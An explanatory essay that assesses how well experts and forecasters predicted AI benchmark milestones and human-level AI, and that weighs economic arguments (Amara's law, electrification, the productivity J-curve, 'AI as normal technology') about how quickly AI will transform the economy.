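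The researchers also had some idea of the order in which AI would reach the milestones. When Levermore randomly shuffled their predicted dates among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31.

Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list separately and reached a similar verdict, finding that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. He was much less impressed by a second survey, in the summer of 2022, in which Grace put the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part before. Nine milestones came earlier than they predicted, and none came later or on time. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given such an early date less than a 10% chance.

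Some of these milestones had already been met. A poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that this would happen in 2027. The researchers may have taken the questions about past milestones for trick questions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones, according to the judges. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

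Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give about the same number whenever they are asked. If they had done only this, their dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and keeping their original dates. For a high-school history essay, the median date was 2023 in the first survey and 2025 in the second. Alexander judged that AI managed this in 2023, so the first survey's forecast was more accurate.

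By mid-2026, ten years had passed since the first survey. Its median forecast was ten years or less for 28 of the 32 milestones. For 15 of these the median was exactly ten years, so the researchers gave each an even chance of being reached by mid-2026. They gave nine others at least a 90% chance, and the remaining four a chance between 50% and 90%. Added up, these chances imply that AI systems should have reached about 18 of the 28. By Alexander's grading, they had reached 11 by mid-2023. Seven more in the following three years would match the forecast, and more than seven would mean that the researchers had been too cautious after all.

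The outcome for some individual milestones is already clear:

- Python code: the median date was 2026. Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, five years early.
- Laundry: the median date was late 2021 for folding it as well as the best humans. Both graders judged this unmet in 2023, so it was late whatever has happened since.
- Angry Birds: the median date was 2020, and both graders judged this unmet too. The researchers had been 90% sure of success by 2022.
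- The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates: the median date for matching its top competitors was 2051, with a 10% chance by 2031. Given the olympiad gold of 2025 and the rise in FrontierMath scores, it seems fair to count this as feasible now, about 25 years early. That is a fresh judgement from results on similar tests, and neither Levermore nor Alexander made it.

### Moving dates for human-level AI

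Forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, so we can only compare them with each other. In 2016 Grace asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was between 2056 and 2061, depending on how analysts combine the responses. She also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which she considered the same question in different words, and the median answer was 2138.

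Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. Respondents asked when the chance of success would reach 50% typically named a date 40 years away, while those asked for the chance of success within 40 years typically answered 30%. Answers that depend this much on wording cannot rest on a detailed picture of how the field will develop.

A survey in late 2019 produced almost the same date as the first. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) obtained usable forecasts from 296 researchers, whose combined answer was 2060. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although a group this small could have shifted that far by chance. The newly surveyed researchers expected several nearer milestones sooner than the 2016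 respondents had, including an AI-written bestseller in 2034 instead of 2059.

By 2023 the median had moved to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or repeating the old habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years. 2047 was 24 years away, which fits that habit. But in 2016 researchers had put it about 45 years away, and if they had kept to that interval, their answer in 2023 would have been 2068. The most obvious explanation for why they changed their minds is the language models developed between the two surveys.

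The forecasts the expert panel made in 2026 are no earlier. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. The panel's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, but it requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in each one.

Metaculus forecasts have moved much further. One of the site's long-running questions is about a fairly modest "general" AI, which would have to pass an American college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and converse competently. The combined forecast began at 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and then, Alexander writes, forecasters added back some 15 years for no clear reason. It dropped again in the spring of 2022, and by 2023 the site's forecasts for this question and a harder one were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The dates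 have barely moved since. Metaculus's list of questions for July 2026 gave August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

The 2025 survey gives little support for moving these dates earlier because benchmark scores have come sooner than forecast. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, with the later group very slightly ahead. Someone can expect high scores and still put human-level AI decades away because they think benchmarks leave out most of what human workers do.

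### Why forecasters undershoot

Some forecasters had missed results that were already public. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva's score of 50.3% was published at about the time they were answering, and most of them evidently hadn't considered it. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. The AI experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

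Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at the bottom, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Other forecasters expected them to rise in a straight line. If a score starts at 6.9% and the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year, the score rises to 17% after one year, 35% after two, 60% after three and 80% after four. A straight line through the first two scores would predict only about 47% after four years.

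A new benchmark may have no trend to extrapolate. In mid-2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, all with poor results. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking instead at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who considered that example could still have expected a low score on MATH, but would have given a high score much more than a negligible chance.

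Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. Some participants in the 2022 tournament argued that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years and that earlier increases could not last. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model that was technically much like GPT-3 but had used far more computing power and performed better. One Metaculus forecaster concluded that Google could now turn money into more capable AI almost automatically. Trends in test scores depend on spending, so forecasters who assume that spending will stay flat will usually expect scores to level off.

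New methods are harder to account for. Minerva's developers had trained it further on a large body of mathematical text, and researchers were finding that models solved more problems if they wrote out the steps first. In his forecast for 2023, Steinhardt listed possible improvements and guessed that only some would happen, but most did. He also forgot that larger models would learn from more data. A forecast built from the improvements someone can name will tend to be too low because it leaves out any others.

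Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, partly for commercial reasons. Several thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of closer scrutiny, but the companies published them anyway. Others remarked that the benchmark looked hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend.

### Tests that developers choose and train for

Benchmark scores can rise more than useful ability does. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised a workshop where more than 150 specialists were already worried about this. Researchers who work on a single set of problems may fit their systems to its peculiarities and overstate their progress. The human scores used for comparison are often too low. Systems that do well on a narrow test can also fail when someone changes the problems slightly. Steinhardt's contest is consistent with this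 last point, because progress fell short of the forecast only on the benchmark of altered pictures.

But the forecasters were predicting scores, and they knew that companies would train for the tests. Some participants in the 2025 survey said they expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. If such training raised scores faster than the forecasters expected, they still underestimated the scores. The objection is stronger against people who take an early score to mean that a system will soon do the corresponding job.

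Flawed problems can distort the gap between forecasts and results in either direction. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified had stopped near 81%, and doubted that faulty problems were the cause because it put the error rate at 5 to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems would limit the score of a system that solved everything correctly to about 84%. The median forecast of 88% may have been too high because the test was faulty rather than because progress was slow.

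FrontierMath also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a corrected edition in June 2026. The close match between the forecast of 40% and the result of 40.7% is therefore partly due to chance.

The choice of tests also creates a bias. Organisers tend to ask about benchmarks that many laboratories are working on, and scores on those rise fastest. Few companies have much reason to work on a task such as playing Angry Birds. Grace's 2016 list is less open to this criticism because she fixed it before anyone knew which tasks would attract investment, and forecasts for the tasks on it were not systematically too early or too late. The evidence that progress comes sooner than forecast is therefore strongest for text, mathematics and code since about 2021, and much weaker for robotics.

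The olympiad result is the hardest to dismiss. The organisers set new problems every year for human contestants, so developers could not have trained on the answers, and both groups in the tournament had thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely. But an olympiad problem is short and self-contained, with a definite standard of success. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many pieces of work going on at once.

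In May 2026 Greg Burnham argued, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, that designers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four familiar features: the problems are text-only, they are short, they are easy to grade, and human experts still do better on them than AI. Longer tasks that are harder to grade would be closer to real work, but forecasters would find it harder to agree on the results.

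## The view that revolutions come late and end up larger

Benchmark scores measure only what an AI system can do, while people who cite Amara's law are usually talking about a technology's effects on work, business and daily life. They expect those effects to fall short of forecasts for years and then exceed them, so a slow start does not lower their long-run expectations.

### A saying of uncertain origin

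Roy Amara ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, for many years. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates his saying to 1978 but gives no source. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, quotes Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984. Saffo thought the saying probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He said Amara considered the point obvious and was uncomfortable having it named after him. Vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s.

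A similar saying was in print by 1965, when J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computing pioneer, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was not claiming it as his own. Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that used two years and ten years, which the quotation site WIST (2023) reproduces.

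Licklider and Gates were writing about what people can achieve in a given time, which is closer to capability than to effects. If their maxim is about capability, recent forecasts for the MATH benchmark contradict its first half, because they were far too low after a single year. Amara's version is about effects, so those forecasts do not test it.

Amara's version is also hard to test because it contains no numbers. Ridley, a science writer, suggests that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. His own example, the internet, does not fit. He counts it from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, so people should have judged it correctly in about 1999. But investors then expected far too much of it, and the prices they were paying for internet companies soon collapsed. The economist Paul Krugman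 had expected far too little a year earlier, when he predicted that it would be clear by 2005 or so that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

### One forecast that is wrong in both directions

A single forecast can still make both of Amara's errors. This happens if the forecaster draws a straight line and the technology follows an S-curve, as benchmark scores often do. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology's effect, on a scale from 0 to 100, to grow by 2 points a year. The actual effect after $t$ years is

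$$E(t)=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.3(t-15)}}.$$

Here 100 is the ceiling, 15 is the year of fastest growth and 0.3 sets how steep the curve is. In year 5 the forecast is 10 and the actual effect is about 5. In year 20 the forecast is 40 and the actual effect is about 82. The effect reaches 10 nearly three years later than forecast and 40 more than six years earlier than forecast.

The same forecast would have been too high throughout if the ceiling had been lower. The last column below shows a second technology, whose effect never exceeds 30 and grows fastest in year 11.

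| Year | Forecast | Effect with a ceiling of 100 | Effect with a ceiling of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 30 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 20 | 40 | 81.8 | 28.1 |

In year 5 nobody can tell these two technologies apart by their effects, and both have achieved less than half of what the forecaster expected. By year 20 one has almost three times the effect of the other. Early disappointment is therefore no evidence of a large effect later, and some technologies never recover from it, so anyone who expects a large effect needs a separate reason.

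### Friction and accumulation

In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein blames both the slow start and the later surprise on the habit of studying the technology and neglecting the economy it enters.

In the short run, technologists overlook the obstacles to adopting new tools. Their customers work in organisations whose departments have separate budgets and priorities. Even when a tool is plainly better, someone has to approve the purchase, check that it works with existing systems, train the staff and win over people who like their routines. Developers often learn what buyers want only by trial and error. VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, discovered that dentists were keen on coloured overlays that they could show to patients. Many patients never have a diagnosed cavity filled, and the overlays helped to persuade them, so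 the company changed its design to suit the dentists.

In the long run, technologists fail to foresee how many separate adaptations will build up. The MP3 format made it practical to send music over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted to do it. But there were no suitable licences or ways to pay, and for some years the main results were lawsuits and falling revenue. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the importance of digital music. Over the next two decades, companies developed licensing terms, online shops, portable players and subscriptions, which together changed how the industry makes and sells music. Greenstein argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because it came from parallel experiments by hundreds of thousands of firms and users, and no one person knew enough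 to foresee the result.

The account of friction convincingly explains why predicted dates slip, but the account of accumulation gives the law weaker support. If nobody can foresee what thousands of firms will do with a technology, forecasts of its long-run effect will have large errors, but they could be too high or too low. Greenstein himself recommends humility about the long run and says only that it "may well be great".

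The economic historian Paul David thought that different people made the two errors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes a "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which enthusiasts see a bright distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When the dates they predicted pass without the expected change, other observers overreact and dismiss the technology. If David is right, the enthusiasts' long-run forecasts may be roughly accurate, and only the disappointed critics underestimate the technology. This claim is more modest than the usual reading of Amara's law, which is that nearly everyone's long-run forecasts are too low.

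### The economic argument

Economists who expect a late and large effect usually rely on four premises:

1. The technology is useful in many industries.
2. Most of its value depends on complements, such as new processes, skills and rules.
3. People need years to develop those complements.
4. Once the complements exist, people find uses that nobody had planned.

A technology that satisfies the first premise, keeps improving and prompts further inventions is called a general-purpose technology. Electricity is the usual example. The label is easy to apply too broadly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, cite a list by other economists that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore not enough to show that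 its effects will match electricity's.

David's list of complements includes new buildings and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property, regulations, habits and tastes. Putting them in place typically takes "decades, rather than years", partly because they depend on each other. A firm has little reason to train staff for equipment it has not bought, or to buy equipment its staff cannot use.

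The internet is good evidence that people find unplanned uses for a technology. Varian (2010), in *Computer Mediated Transactions*, calls it a "lab experiment that got loose". Researchers created it without an obvious business model, and it beat commercial networks such as AOL and Minitel because it gave users more freedom to invent things. Users combined a basic set of parts to build a huge number of web applications.

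The need for complements explains a delay. Unplanned uses could make the final effect larger than forecast, but only if forecasters did not allow for them. Success is also uncertain. David warned that firms can put resources into methods they later abandon, and that these losses can outweigh the gains.

### Electric motors

According to the history site HNN, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet David (1990), the paper that made the comparison between electricity and computers famous, found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and only 8% of those in towns. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both forms of electrification took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

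A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners built factories on several floors around the engine and placed machines where the belts could reach them, so the power system determined the path that work took through the building. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept the same layout, shafts and belts, and gained little except cheaper power.

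Many owners then installed several motors, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Engineers could then arrange the machines on one floor, in the order the work passed through them. Materials moved faster, with less carrying back and forth. Buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and a foreman could rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

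As a made-up example, suppose power makes up 4% of a factory's costs, and an electric motor cuts the power bill by a quarter. The owner saves 1% of total costs. If a new layout instead lets the same workers and equipment make 30% more goods for the same total cost, each item costs 23% less.

Factory owners had reason to wait. David and Wright explain that the old factories still worked and that scrapping them was unprofitable. Electricity from the power companies also became much cheaper after about 1914. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

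Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, rose in the same decade. In American manufacturing it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of industries. One would expect such a broad rise from a technology that almost every factory used, and separate inventions in a few industries can't easily explain it.

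David and Wright attribute the boom to electrification and scarcer labour occurring together. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong new reason to use labour well and keep experienced workers. Another technology may therefore not produce a similar boom, even once enough firms have adopted it.

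The motor case is strong evidence that effects can come decades after a working product, but much weaker evidence that people underestimate them. David remarks that farsighted engineers at the turn of the century had foreseen profound changes in factories, shops and homes. They were right about the size of the change, though it still took about twenty years to arrive.

### Computers

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The review ran in the *New York Times* on 12 July, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*. Economists soon called the puzzle the Solow paradox. David thought an observer in 1900 could have made the same remark about electric generators.

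*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that output per hour in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, while firms were buying computers in huge numbers. Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2% to 0.3% a year.

David sorted the explanations into three kinds: statisticians might be measuring output badly, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might be real but require a long and costly transition, as they had with electricity. He had argued for the third since 1989 and thought productivity growth could recover strongly, though not automatically.

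Total factor productivity growth in American nonfarm businesses recovered to 1.3% a year from 1995 to 1998, up from 0.6% in the first half of the decade. David noted in early 2000 that many economists were still waiting to see whether this was a passing effect of the business cycle. The faster growth lasted until about 2004, long enough to count as a success for those who had urged patience.

The computer boom faded after about nine years. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to Australian economists, Syverson (2022) reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021. The boom in electrified factories, by contrast, began an era of fast growth that, by David and Wright's account, lasted into the 1970s. The measured productivity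 gains from computers came late, as the law predicts, but it is hard to argue that they ended up larger than enthusiasts had expected.

The comparison with electricity has another weakness. Productivity growth had slowed by the mid-1970s, when few workers used a computer, so reorganisation around computers probably did not cause most of the slowdown. The economist Daniel Sichel, whose work David discusses, had a simpler explanation: computers had not reversed the slowdown because hardware and software were still too small a part of the economy's capital. He estimated that they added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth. David accepted that this might be right about computers, but replied that it did not explain why productivity growth had collapsed.

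### Hidden investment and the productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that the long transition to a general-purpose technology comes with an error in measurement. Firms that adopt the technology spend heavily on training, software and new ways of working. National statistics count little of this spending as investment, although it creates assets that will help the firms produce more later.

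A firm that makes 100 units a year might divert 5% of its work to reorganisation, which cuts its output to 95 units. Its labour and equipment have not changed, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. But the firm has also produced a better organisation, worth about 5 units if the managers judged the trade-off correctly, so its true output is still about 100. After four years it stops reorganising and makes 110 units with the same labour and equipment. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, from 95 to 110. A graph of measured productivity would dip and then rise above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

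The final figure overstates the firm's gain in efficiency. The firm has given up 20 units over four years to reorganise. If investments normally earn 10% a year, 2 of the 10 extra units are an ordinary return on that investment, as they would be if the firm had bought a machine, and only the other 8 are a gain in efficiency. Statisticians who leave the reorganisation out of the firm's capital will count all 10 as a gain in efficiency.

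The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Standard growth accounting divides the growth of output into parts:

$$g_Y=s_K\,g_K+s_N\,g_N+g_A$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. $g_A$ is the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that capital and labour don't account for. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% with a share of 0.3, and labour by 1% with a share of 0.7, the inputs account for 1.9 percentage points of growth and productivity for 1.1.

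Because productivity is whatever remains, any output or capital that statisticians miss will distort it. For one kind of equipment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive this error:

$$g_A^{\text{true}}-g_A^{\text{measured}}=\left(\frac{\lambda}{z}-1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I-g_K)$$

$z$ is the price of a unit of equipment, and $\lambda$ is what the unit is worth once installed, including the training and reorganisation that go with it. If $\lambda/z$ is 3, every dollar of visible spending comes with two dollars of hidden investment. $zI/Y$ is visible spending as a share of output, and $g_I$ is the growth rate of that spending.

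Suppose $\lambda/z$ is 3 and visible spending is 2% of output. Early on, spending grows by 20% a year and the capital stock by 5%. The error is $2\times0.02\times0.15=0.006$, so official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. Later, spending grows by 2% a year and the stock by 7%, so official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points. When both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still making hidden investments.

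To estimate $\lambda/z$, the economists used share prices, assuming that investors value what accountants leave out. They found that each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with about $1.90 to $3.00 of a firm's market value. After a similar correction for computer hardware and software, they put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), puts it 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

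These corrections are large, but they do little to explain why growth slowed after 2004. The rise from 11.3% to 15.9% implies that official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those thirteen years. The estimates start in 1961, and 11.3% spread over the years from then to 2004 is about 0.25 points a year, so the average understatement was nearly as large before the slowdown as after it.

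### Can the J-curve excuse any disappointment?

A believer in the J-curve can explain any poor productivity figure by saying that firms are still investing. If that explanation is always available, poor figures can never count against the theory, so good figures are not evidence for it.

The equation does set limits, because hidden investment has to be large enough to account for the missing output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether it could be for AI. American output grew by 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 but by only 2.17% from 2010 to 2017, a difference of 0.55 percentage points, or $107 billion a year in the 2017 economy. Companies' visible investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so explaining the whole shortfall would have required $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each visible dollar. They considered that plausible, since an earlier study had put the market value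 of a dollar of computer equipment as high as $11.80. But AI investment in 2013 was only about a quarter as large, so explaining the same shortfall then would have required $11 to $16 per dollar. They concluded that AI was unlikely to account for much of the shortfall in the earlier years.

This check depends on share prices being accurate. If investors are too excited about a technology, the method will count their enthusiasm as hidden investment, and the estimate will be largest in a bubble.

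Two kinds of observation would count against the J-curve without using stock market data. The first concerns timing. The dip depends on spending that grows faster than the stock of capital. If spending on a technology levelled off, the capital stock caught up, and measured productivity still failed to rise over the following years, the missing output was probably never an investment. The second would come from comparing firms or industries, because those that have reorganised most thoroughly should gain more than those that have merely bought the equipment. The history of electric motors fits a version of this prediction. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that had electrified further, and that this relationship grew stronger during the 1920s. For AI, productivity figures since 2023 cover too few years to settle the matter.

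The J-curve theory does not specify how long the dip in productivity should last. About four decades passed between the first generating stations and the factory boom of the 1920s. Solow made his remark roughly two decades into the computer age, eight years before productivity growth picked up. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve can keep asking for a few more years unless they name a deadline in advance.

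The J-curve also supports only half of Amara's law. It explains why measured gains can arrive late, but the economist has to assume how large they will eventually be. The firm in the example might have made 97 units instead of 110 after its four years of reorganisation, and its accounts up to that point would have looked the same.

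## The view that AI will spread no faster than earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities keep growing quickly. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that people must turn AI into products, learn to use them and rearrange their work, which takes time with any technology. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

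The essay came out two weeks after the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group thinks that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology, and that the companies building AI will be among its most important users.

### Four steps from a method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its economic effects into four steps. This table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference:

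| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Application in products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether the product helps its users | Systems that can do a task do not yet do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
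| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

The benchmark scores that surprised forecasters measure only the first step. A language model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers do not answer bar exam questions all day.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where crashes are dangerous, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress on other consequential tasks that nobody can simulate well.

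As evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, they cite their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as setting insurance prices or predicting reoffending. Most of these systems used statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to understand, so their failures are harder to foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms.

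Better technology does not remove institutional obstacles by itself. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the disadvantages of not modernising are clear. In law and scientific research, competition may cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write documents at half the cost, they may write twice as many.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed since

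In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that many readers had come to agree with them for the wrong reason, which was disappointment with OpenAI's new model, GPT-5. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, so they thought neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This means that only evidence about the later steps, not benchmark results, can refute it.

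Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted to misjudging how AI differs from earlier technologies in the speed of access. In the 1990s people waited years for computers and internet connections to become affordable, and gradually learned to use them during that time. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the feeling of unusual speed as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. They estimate that instant access has made the whole process of adoption only slightly faster, because learning and reorganisation still take as long as before.

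Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has changed more. The original essay claimed that its argument would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. The guide repeated this claim, but conceded in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

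This concedes that better AI could remove obstacles to its own use, since otherwise self-improvement would be no reason to abandon the framework. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement, the pace of adoption and the obstacles to adoption. Their timescale has not changed, however. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan again predicted that the main effects would take "decades, not months or years".

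### How long earlier technologies took

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies over the past two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added newer digital and energy technologies. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

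These averages are a poor guide to when AI will reach any given country. They include poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions, and both studies found that lags have become shorter. The predicted date also depends on what counts as the invention of AI. A 47-year lag ends in 2003 if it starts with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, but in 2064 if it starts in 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models.

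Adoption includes how widely a technology is used as well as how soon it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still be used slowly and unevenly. The claim that AI will spread no faster than earlier technologies is much more plausible for how thoroughly people and firms use AI than for first use, where it goes against the historical trend of new technologies arriving sooner and sooner.

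Histories of technology may overstate how much invention matters compared with use. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained power from past technological revolutions were those that spread new technologies through their economies, which were not always the countries that pioneered them.

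### Why AI might be different

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong users. A hospital needs meetings, a budget, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing a question. The software runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in plain language, so employees can use it without their employer's approval, and many do, against company policy. The AI Futures Project calls putting AI into a workflow "near-trivial" and compares it to consulting a paralegal.

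Fitting AI into a company's operations is harder than asking a chatbot a question. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, to help with tasks like recommending pesticides to farmers. It would have little reason to do this if the software could integrate itself. People who expect rapid adoption predict that more capable systems will learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

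The AI Futures Project also rejects the comparison with self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so nothing in the task requires two decades of practice. AI systems need more experience because they learn less from each example, and that could improve. This is a good answer to the claim that learning must be slow, but it leaves out the time that regulators, insurers and passengers may need before they trust a system that has already learned to drive.

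The two sides disagree most about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project expects the pace to depend on the boldest users, and its AI 2027 scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In July 2025 the US Defense Department also signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026. But national productivity also depends on the cautious majority, because a few bold firms cannot raise average output much if most of the economy works as before.

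### Users and hours

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix and other services. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading because social networks are little use until a person's friends have joined, and Netflix required a subscription. Threads, a social network promoted through Instagram, grew as fast as ChatGPT at first and then disappointed. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

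They also argue that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it, since it had only about 200 million users a year later. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, messages also grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025, so the average user was sending more of them.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also found that people had taken up AI faster than most earlier technologies. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Personal computers, the closest comparison, took three years from their first mass-market release to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

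The comparison exaggerates how much people value AI unless it is corrected for price, because someone who spends a month's wages on a computer expects to use it a great deal, while someone who tries a free chatbot may not. There is no reason to make this correction when forecasting how quickly AI will spread, because the low price is one of the things that help it spread.

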